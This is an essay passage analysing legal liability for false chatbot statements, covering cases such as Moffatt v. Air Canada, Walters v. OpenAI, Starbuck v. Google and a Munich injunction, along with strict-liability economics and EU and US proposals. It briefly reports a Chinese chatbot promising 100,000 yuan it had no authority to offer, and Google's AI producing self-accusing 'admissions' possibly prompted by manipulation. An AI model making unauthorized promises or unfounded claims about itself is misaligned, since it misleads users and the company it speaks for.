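Few courts have applied any of these rules to statements written by AI, and as of early December 2026 none appears to have held a company liable for fraud over one. The main decisions concern negligence and *defamation*, the law on false statements that damage someone's reputation. Defamation is a useful comparison because American law requires some claimants to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, much as the lender's borrowers would have to do in a fraud claim.

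### A wrong answer about an air fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer included a link to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

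Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction, but did not get it. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt never used the term. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. The claim did not require proof that anyone at Air Canada knew the information was wrong.

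Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link did not help Air Canada either, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

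He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The award should have been C$20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not discuss how it had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot made mistakes. The airline gave him no information about either, or about what kind of chatbot it was. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the contradiction between two parts of the site. The decision does not bind other courts, and it is a poor guide to how much care is enough, because an airline with good evidence of testing might have won.

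It better supports the simpler point that a business is responsible for its own chatbot. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German appeals court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since also held a business responsible. It found a medical practice liable for misleading claims that its website chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

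The lender's borrowers have a stronger negligence claim than Moffatt did. Moffatt won even though the airline's false answer linked to the correct information. The borrowers can also point to the cancelled audit, while nothing in the *Moffatt* decision shows that Air Canada skipped a check.

### Actual malice

Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States must prove *actual malice* by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. Recklessness here means publishing the statement despite having serious doubts about it, so carelessness is not enough.

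The rule comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement about the civil rights movement that contained several errors, including the number of times police had arrested Martin Luther King. News stories in its files would have revealed some of the errors, but nobody had checked the files. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these stories did not prove that the newspaper *knew* the advertisement was false. The necessary state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people at the newspaper responsible for publishing it.

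Under the strict "brought home" rule of attribution, a claimant cannot combine what several employees innocently know, or argue that a company knows whatever is on its servers. The rule works well for a newspaper, where an editor or advertising manager decides what to print. It is much less clear who is responsible for publishing a chatbot's answer, since nobody at the company reads it first.

### Walters v. OpenAI

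In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT's response included a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI in Georgia.

The judge refused to dismiss the case at the start and gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Two years later, after the parties had exchanged evidence, she granted OpenAI *summary judgment*, which ends a case without a trial because the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She gave three independent reasons.

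The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings about it. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open his link to the complaint, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He was a public figure, with a radio audience of more than a million, so he had to prove actual malice. The judge found that he had not even proved negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Walters argued instead that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error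 however careful it was.

Walters did not show actual malice, because there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not call an expert to disagree. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. He also had not asked for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

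In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), law professor Eric Goldman calls the lawsuit terrible and warns against learning too much from it. He points out that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nobody could win a case of this kind. He also notes a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, since a company that size largely sets them.

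His caution about the warnings seems right. The judge relied on what Riehl knew and on his disbelief of the accusation. OpenAI would have had a much harder case if the reader had never used ChatGPT and had cancelled a contract with Walters because of its answer.

The ruling on actual malice will probably matter more. The judge required awareness of the particular falsehood, so a developer's knowledge of its model's error rate can never amount to actual malice by itself. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made false statements, and with so many users it could be practically certain that some would damage someone's reputation, but it did not know which statements or which people. *Global-Tech* similarly requires more than a "known risk" for willful blindness.

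Around the turn of 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China also required a user to prove that a chatbot's developer was at fault, and it found no fault. The chatbot had given the user false information about a university campus and, when the user objected, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The court held that this promise did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable care, partly by warning users about errors.

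### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, including accusations of serious crimes. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge refused on July 24, 2026.

In that ruling, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court decided only that the case may continue. The judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and draw every reasonable inference in his favor. Delaware's standard is unusually easy to meet, because a claim survives if success is *possible*. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, and investors suing for securities fraud need a "strong inference" of guilt. Google also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge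 did not decide that question.

Starbuck had been complaining since at least December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him to help. Two months later she told him that she had not succeeded and had resigned. By then Google had combined Bard with Gemini, its newer AI product. Starbuck later sent Google's legal department letters that were dated or received on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those letters, between August 14 and October 17.

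Starbuck's letters to Google are the main difference from *Walters*. Nobody had told OpenAI about the false accusation before Riehl received it, whereas Starbuck says he warned Google and it did nothing. The judge said he could win if, for example, the letters identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and those people could have fixed the problem but didn't. She did not know whether any of this had happened, and neither side had given her the letters.

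Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not to the engineers in charge of the AI. This could be a good defense under the "brought home" rule, which counts the lawyers' knowledge only if they were among the people responsible for the publication. The judge noted a "dearth of caselaw" on applying the rule to an alleged AI defamer. She was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the responsible group, especially since managing such a system takes a team. After the parties exchange evidence, Starbuck will still have to identify individuals who had actual malice.

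Google could also argue that it had no time to act before the earliest statements, which came only two weeks after the first letter and two days after the second. That argument is weaker for the last statement, which came 66 days after the second letter.

The content of the letters matters even more. If one of them quoted an accusation that the AI later repeated, whoever read it had reason to know that the repetition was false. If the AI later falsely accused him of a different crime, the letter is weaker evidence, but it would still have warned Google that its AI was making false criminal accusations against this particular man, which is far more specific than knowing that chatbots make mistakes. A person who received such a warning and did nothing might well have had serious doubts about the next accusation.

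### The chatbot's admission

Starbuck also relied on responses that Google's AI generated about itself. According to his complaint, these included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically, and of giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users.

Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's admission of bias while insisting that it constantly lied about him, and suggested that he had obtained the admission with manipulative prompts. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson who made a similar point when he sued: "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

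The judge let both admissions stand only because she could not resolve doubts against Starbuck before seeing any evidence. She reasoned that the AI might have been able to examine its own design, found that Google built it to defame people like him, and reported this accurately. She called the theory sensational. Chatbots' reports about themselves are unreliable, so the admission should carry little weight later in the case unless Google's training records or internal messages support it.

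Her reasoning about fabricated sources is more doubtful. Starbuck alleged that the AI had made up its sources, and the judge noted that courts can treat fabrication as evidence of actual malice. This makes sense for a human journalist, who knows that an invented source does not exist. But when a language model invents one, nobody at the company necessarily knows. Unless a court attributes the model's own "knowledge" to Google, the invented sources show that the system was unreliable, not that a person there was lying.

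Starbuck has to prove all this because both sides agree, for now, that he is a public figure. Private claimants usually need to prove only negligence. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI-generated search summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company could win without showing that anyone at Google knew about the error.

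### The Munich injunction

In January 2026, anyone who searched Google for a certain Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" saw an *AI Overview*, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also accused the publisher and a related company of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and connected them with other businesses. It cited a law firm's article that was about someone else.

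The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints at that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A similar summary was still appearing on February 10. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

On May 28, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) granted a preliminary injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a court can order whoever caused an unlawful interference to stop, even if they were not at fault, so the court did not have to ask what anyone at Google knew or intended. Intent also did not affect what the summary meant, because German courts ask how a reasonable and unbiased audience would understand it.

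The dispute was mostly about whose statement it was. Google argued that it only ran a search engine and automatically displayed other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 2018 that search engines need to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines and that they cannot check every page they list.

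The Munich court held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarizes the court's reasons. The overview used its own words and structure. It made claims that none of the linked pages contained. And if Google were not responsible, the publishers could not sue anyone, because no other website had made those claims. The court added that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, and that people don't need AI summaries to search the internet.

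Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court answered that a publisher remains liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The overview made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be wrong. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

By the time the court ruled, the disputed text had disappeared. Google attributed this to machine learning and argued that an injunction was no longer necessary. The court disagreed because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its system would produce the same claims again.

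Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The court suggested that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone points out a possible violation, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected the idea that Google could ignore a complaint just because the violation was not *obvious*.

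The court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. It reasoned that an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction, so it saw the overview mainly as a commercial activity. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that a program has no liberty to protect. The publishers still lost on two points, because they had not shown that it was false to say they worked with a particular debt collector, and another sentence they complained about did not appear in either overview.

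The injunction does not compensate the publishers for lost business. German law generally requires intent or negligence for damages. A similar order against the lender would stop its chatbot from misstating the fee but would not return the $600,000. The ruling may also be overturned, since Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, a news report from June. There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by early December 2026.

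### What English courts might do

English courts have not yet decided a comparable case. The best guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement, which is not binding but could be influential. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* notes that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce. A High Court judge adopted the Taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication in 2019.

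The Taskforce covers three claims over false statements: negligent misstatement, deceit and defamation. For each, the claimant must first connect the chatbot's words to a person or company. Freshfields explains that a connection is more likely if a business presents the chatbot as speaking for it, adopts the chatbot's statements, or publishes them without adequate oversight. The lender presented its chatbot as speaking for it and probably published the chatbot's statements without adequate oversight.

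Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs committed by a legal person, so it can't be vicariously liable for a chatbot's. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

A person can commit deceit without meaning to harm anyone. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The speaker must also intend the other person to act on it. Having a good motive or hoping that nobody will lose money is no defense.

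Deceit by chatbot would be easiest to establish if a manager learned that a lender's chatbot was telling borrowers repayment is free, and left it running because its satisfaction scores were good. She would know the statement was false, and the lender deployed the chatbot so that customers would rely on its answers. A manager who strongly suspected the answer was false and did not care would be in nearly the same position.

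The original lender example is harder. A borrower could argue that *Derry v Peek* treats a statement made without belief as fraudulent, and that nobody at the lender believed the false answer. That argument would make every false statement by an unsupervised chatbot deceit, and a court would probably reject it. The judges in *Derry v Peek* were describing a dishonest speaker, who knows what they are saying and does not believe it. Nobody at the lender knew the answer existed, so nobody had a view on whether it was true.

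Combining the engineer's knowledge with the contracts officer's would not establish deceit either. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but the agent who praised it to buyers did not. The buyers lost their claim for deceit because neither man had been dishonest. The owner would have been liable if he had deliberately kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead buyers. By analogy, a lender that deliberately left the fee out of its chatbot's instructions, hoping the chatbot would answer "free", should be liable for deceit.

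Negligent misstatement avoids these problems and, as in *Moffatt*, is the borrowers' natural claim. But a court can reduce the damages if the claimant was also careless, which it cannot do for deceit. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports the Taskforce's view that a reduction is less likely for an ordinary user than for a business. A homeowner who trusted the lender's chatbot would probably recover the full $300, while a property company that never opened its loan contract might not.

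On defamation, the Taskforce changed its position after consulting on a draft, and now asks whether a company "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is more likely to meet this test if it manually reviews the output before publication, or if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A company that stops reviewing its chatbot's answers may therefore still be liable, because the second factor may still apply.

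Once a company counts as the publisher, English law is far stricter than American law. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic story about a churchwarden it called Artemus Jones, believing it had invented him. A real barrister with the same name won damages. A chatbot does something similar when it invents a scandal and attaches a real person's name to it. Under *Hulton*, the company could not defend itself by showing that nobody there had heard of that person.

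### How much does the required fault explain?

The table compares the four most detailed decisions.

| Decision | Fault required | Had the claimant warned the company? | Did a reader believe the statement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Negligence | No | Yes, Moffatt | C$650.88 in damages |
| *Walters* | Actual malice | No | No | Claim failed |
| *Starbuck* | Actual malice | Yes, according to Starbuck | Possibly, since he says two people asked him about the claims | Case continues |
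| Munich | None for an injunction | Yes | The court did not require proof | Injunction against most of the statements |

The results broadly follow how much fault each claimant had to prove. The two who did not have to prove that anyone knew about the false statement are the only two who have won. The fault rule clearly mattered in *Moffatt*, because nothing in the decision suggests that anyone at Air Canada knew about the false answer before Moffatt complained, so a fraud claim on the same facts would have failed.

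Fault mattered much less in *Walters*. Walters would have lost even if Georgia had not required fault, because the only known reader did not believe the accusation and Walters had suffered no damage. *Starbuck* has depended so far on Delaware's generous test for letting a case continue. Under the stricter test for securities fraud, the judge would have had to consider whether an ordinary hallucination was the more convincing explanation, and Google might have won already.

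How easily the company could have checked the statement also seems to matter. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answer with its own fare policy, and Google could have compared the overview with the pages it linked to. OpenAI had no comparable source for checking statements about everyone a user might mention. The lender is in the same position as Air Canada, since it needed to check one fee against its own contracts.

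The decisions differ on warnings to readers, but their facts differ too. Riehl was an experienced user who received repeated warnings, some about the document he was asking about. The Munich court found no warning in the overview, and the Canadian tribunal saw no reason for a customer to distrust the airline's own website. A general notice under the lender's chat window that answers may contain mistakes would fall between these cases. A borrower who asks a lender about its own fee also has more reason to trust the answer than Riehl had.

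Complaints to the company could matter even more, because they can change which claims are available. Suppose that ten weeks into the year, a borrower sends the lender a letter quoting the chatbot's false answer. If the errors are spread evenly, about 385 borrowers have already lost $300 each, and they can prove only negligence. The other 1,615 may also have a fraud claim if they can show that the letter reached someone who had the power to correct the chatbot and did not correct it.

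## Would strict liability work better than proof of fault?

Under strict liability, the lender would owe its borrowers $600,000 no matter how carefully it had tested the chatbot. Economists judge a liability rule partly by whether it gives companies a reason to prevent the mistakes that are worth preventing, since preventing every mistake may cost more than the mistakes do.

### Which safeguards are worth buying?

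Suppose the lender can cut false answers from 2% of conversations to 0.5% by spending $200,000 a year on software that compares the chatbot's answers with the loan contract. For another $180,000, staff could review doubtful answers and cut the rate to 0.1%. For simplicity, suppose also that the $300 fee exactly covers the cost of processing an early repayment. Each false answer then wastes $300 of work that the borrower did not want at that price.

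| | No safeguard | Software | Software and staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers a year | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $200,000 | $380,000 |
| Borrowers' losses | $600,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost | $600,000 | $350,000 | $410,000 |

The software prevents $450,000 of losses for $200,000, so it is worth buying. The staff review isn't worth its $180,000 cost because it prevents only $120,000 of losses.

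Under negligence, a lender owes its borrowers $600,000 if it skips the software. If it buys the software, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so 500 borrowers bear the remaining $150,000 in losses. Under strict liability, the lender pays for every false answer, but it still does best by buying the software and skipping the staff review. The chatbot is therefore equally accurate under both rules, but strict liability makes the lender compensate the remaining 500 borrowers.

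Strict liability can also change whether the lender runs the chatbot at all. Suppose the chatbot's only benefit is saving $300,000 a year in staff costs. Under negligence, the lender spends $200,000 on the software and comes out $100,000 ahead, while borrowers lose $150,000. The borrowers lose more than the lender gains, but the lender has no financial reason to stop. Under strict liability, the lender must also cover the borrowers' losses, which raises its costs to $350,000, so it drops the chatbot. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence encourages people to be careful, while strict liability also makes them consider whether a risky activity is worth doing.

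His argument is weaker when customers share the benefit. If borrowers also gain $200,000 worth of convenience that the lender can't charge them for, the chatbot is worth keeping, but a strictly liable lender would still drop it. Negligence would work better in that case.

Courts need less information under strict liability. To apply negligence properly, a court has to know what each safeguard would have cost and how many errors it would have prevented, and the company holds most of that information. Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Under strict liability, the company weighs the cost of safeguards against the cost of errors itself, and the court only has to know that the answer was false and what it cost the user.

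The lender might object that borrowers who are sure of compensation will stop checking their contracts. But with the software in place, the average loss is only $1.50 per conversation, so it would be wasteful for every customer to spend even five minutes looking up the fee.

### When few customers claim

These calculations assume that every misled borrower files a claim. Many people would not bother over $300, and some would never realize that the chatbot had misled them. The next table shows the lender's costs when only some misled borrowers file claims.

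| Share of borrowers who claim | Strict liability, with software | Strict liability, without | Negligence, with software | Negligence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $350,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 40% | $260,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| 25% | $237,500 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

If one borrower in four claims, neither strict liability nor negligence gives the lender a reason to buy the software. Negligence does so when more than a third of borrowers claim, and strict liability when more than 44% do. The threshold is lower under negligence because buying the software ends the lender's liability, whereas under strict liability it only reduces it.

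That advantage may disappear in practice, because the share of borrowers who file claims depends on the rule. Proving negligence may require an expert witness, which makes no sense to recover $300. Under strict liability, a borrower would need only a copy of the conversation and a receipt for the fee, and could manage without a lawyer.

A court could also multiply the damages. If one borrower in four claims and each receives four times the loss, the lender's costs return to $350,000 with the software and $600,000 without it. But the right multiple is hard to choose. If only one borrower in ten claims, fourfold damages leave the lender paying $260,000 with the software and $240,000 without it, so skipping the software is still slightly cheaper. And if the prospect of $1,200 for a $300 loss persuades everyone to claim, even a lender that bought the software owes $600,000 in damages.

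### The auditing problem

Strict liability removes one reason not to test a chatbot, because a company can no longer lose an otherwise defensible case when a test report proves it knew about the problem. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, 1997), which is mainly about crimes by employees, describes another reason that remains. A company that looks for wrongdoing may prevent some of it, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and then has to pay for it.

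Suppose the lender has bought the software and is considering an audit of last year's conversations. The audit cannot undo the errors, but it would raise the share discovered from 25% to 75%. The lender's payments would rise from $37,500 to $112,500, in addition to the cost of the audit. Fourfold damages gave the lender a reason to buy the software, but they also give it a strong reason not to look for the remaining errors, because its payments would rise from $150,000 to $450,000.

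Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to lower the penalty for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. One way is to treat the fourfold payment as $300 of compensation and a $900 penalty, and waive the penalty for a lender that audits and reports. That lender would pay $112,500, compared with $150,000 without an audit. It would gain from any audit that cost less than $37,500, and more borrowers would get their money back. The lender would still want the software, because without the software an audit would uncover $450,000 of losses.

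The remedy brings back some of the inquiry into the company's conduct that strict liability was supposed to avoid, because someone has to decide whether the audit was thorough and the report honest. But those decisions affect only the penalty, so a borrower can recover the $300 without waiting for them.

### What the EU's new directive covers

Strict liability for software is about to become law across the European Union. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces a 1985 directive written for physical goods. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a product counts as new if it is substantially modified, including through an AI system's continuous learning.

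The directive expressly makes software a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defect, even if it took every possible care.

However, this liability covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used for professional purposes are mostly excluded. It does not cover *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damaged property or data, so neither the borrowers' $300 nor the investors' losses on their shares would count. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm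 to people, but not for lost money.

If a misleading output injures someone, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine, a claim is still difficult because the directive's introductory notes exclude *information* from the definition of a product. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

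When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the defect probably lies in the software that generated it, though the developer could argue that the dose is also just information. The directive's notes support treating the software as defective, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Under the same notes, a warning alone does not make a defective product safe, so a disclaimer under the chat window would not be a complete defense.

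The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to explain how the AI system works. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence that it had to disclose, or if the product breaks certain safety rules, such as a legal requirement to keep logs. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

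Manufacturers also have a *development-risk defence*, which lets a company escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company itself knew, so a company can't use the defence just because it chose not to test. EU countries can withdraw the defence for particular types of product.

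### The proposals that have not become law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. Because the directive would have relied on each country's own fault law, it could have helped people whose only loss was financial, in countries that compensate such losses.

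The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate, while the center-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison is a poor argument for another law, because the new product directive already covers software that injures people or damages their homes. A false answer about a fee, which the directive does not cover, would have been a better example.

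There is also a gap for harm done during testing. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, described lawmakers' concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The product directive compensates only individuals, not businesses. It also might not cover a model that its developer was still testing and had never put on the market.

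American proposals cover more kinds of loss, but none has passed. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, defines harm to include financial and reputational injury. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable if the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when they distributed it.

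The lender's borrowers would have trouble with that phrase, since it is odd to call a wrong answer about $300 dangerous. They might also be suing the wrong company. Under the bill, a business that only deploys a system is liable mainly if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses it, and tuning that the developer expected would not count as a substantial modification. If the developer was solvent and already a party to the case, the court would have to dismiss the lender, leaving the borrowers to pursue a developer that knew nothing about their fee. They could reply that the lender was also a developer because it designed the finished chatbot, and the bill's definition is broad enough to make that plausible.

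In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. It contains similar rules on negligence, strict liability and financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says the bill is unlikely to advance in that form. Two days after the draft's release, the White House published a framework that would instead shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) explains.

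Later proposals have focused on other dangers. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a broader plan to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The borrowers would again prefer a law that makes the lender liable.

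Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who will then control both houses, are preparing new bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Why not make deception a strict liability crime?

A civil judgment for $300 only moves a loss from a borrower to the lender, but a conviction for deception implies that the lender lied, and on the original facts nobody there did. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). A part-time scrap collector had taken rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, believing they were abandoned. The Court held that theft still required intent even though Congress had left the word out of the statute.

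Taking care would also not protect a company from liability. Even with both safeguards, the lender's chatbot would give about 100 false answers a year, so the company would commit a crime roughly twice a week. Every other company with a chatbot would have much the same problem. Prosecutors could not charge them all, so whether a company became a criminal would depend on whether prosecutors chose to charge it. Human clerks make mistakes too, so the only reliable way to obey the law would be to stop answering questions.

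A third objection is that strict liability would erase useful distinctions. If the same offence covered a lender that programmed its chatbot to lie and a lender whose chatbot made a rare mistake, people could learn little from a conviction about what the lender had done.

These objections are weaker against a minor regulatory offence with a modest fine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, without proof that he had intended any violation. He was fined $250. Tesco's washing powder case also concerned an offence that required no guilty mind, and hardly anyone would have taken a conviction to mean that Tesco was a fraud. A legislature could create an offence of giving customers a false price through a chatbot, as long as neither its name nor its penalty suggested dishonesty.

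### What the US Constitution allows

American defamation law mostly rules out strict liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a magazine published by the far-right John Birch Society had falsely called the lawyer Elmer Gertz a Leninist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Supreme Court held that Gertz, as a private figure, could recover his actual losses without proving actual malice. States could choose their own standard for such cases "so long as they do not impose liability without fault".

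A state therefore could not make Google strictly liable for everything false that its AI writes about private people, at least on matters of public concern. A state may have more room on private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building company had gone bankrupt, because a student working for the agency had attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the company. The Court allowed damages beyond proven losses without proof of actual malice, because the report was of purely private concern. It did not settle whether a state could also drop the fault requirement. A chatbot's false answer to one person about a local builder would raise that question again.

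Ayres and Balkin would avoid the conflict with *Gertz* by using negligence. They compare a defamatory chatbot to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist, and would ask whether its designers tested it, filtered its outputs and kept it up to date. A negligence standard is compatible with *Gertz* for private figures, but it would still conflict with the actual malice rule for public figures unless courts accept their argument that the rule has no purpose when the author is a program.

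The lender's chatbot raises a much easier constitutional question. The Supreme Court gives advertising and other commercial speech less protection than political or artistic speech, and under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), misleading commercial speech gets none. The usual justification is that a business can check facts about its own products more easily than anyone else, and has a profit motive to keep advertising even if the law is strict. Both points apply to a lender describing its own fee. The FTC's deception test has never required intent, and a law making the lender refund misled borrowers would probably survive for the same reason.

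Selling access to a chatbot does not turn all its answers into commercial speech, any more than charging for a newspaper turns its articles into advertisements. American courts have also been reluctant to apply strict product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, picked and ate a poisonous species, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

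A general-purpose chatbot that discusses mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, although its developer, unlike the encyclopedia's publisher, built the system that generated the text. A lender's chatbot that quotes a fee is more like the chart. Strict liability is therefore much easier to justify when a business's chatbot misstates the business's own terms than when a developer's chatbot is wrong about the world.

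### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

Economists usually want the loss to fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For a false answer about a fee, that is nearly always the deployer, in this case the lender, which has the contract, chose the chatbot's instructions and can see the complaints.

Some errors are cheaper for a model's developer to prevent than for the businesses that use the model. Suppose a flaw costs customers a total of $10,000 at each of 1,000 businesses, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The fix would prevent $10 million in losses, but no single business would pay for it. If only the businesses are liable, the developer has a reason to fix the flaw only if they can pass their losses back to the developer or threaten to buy a different model.

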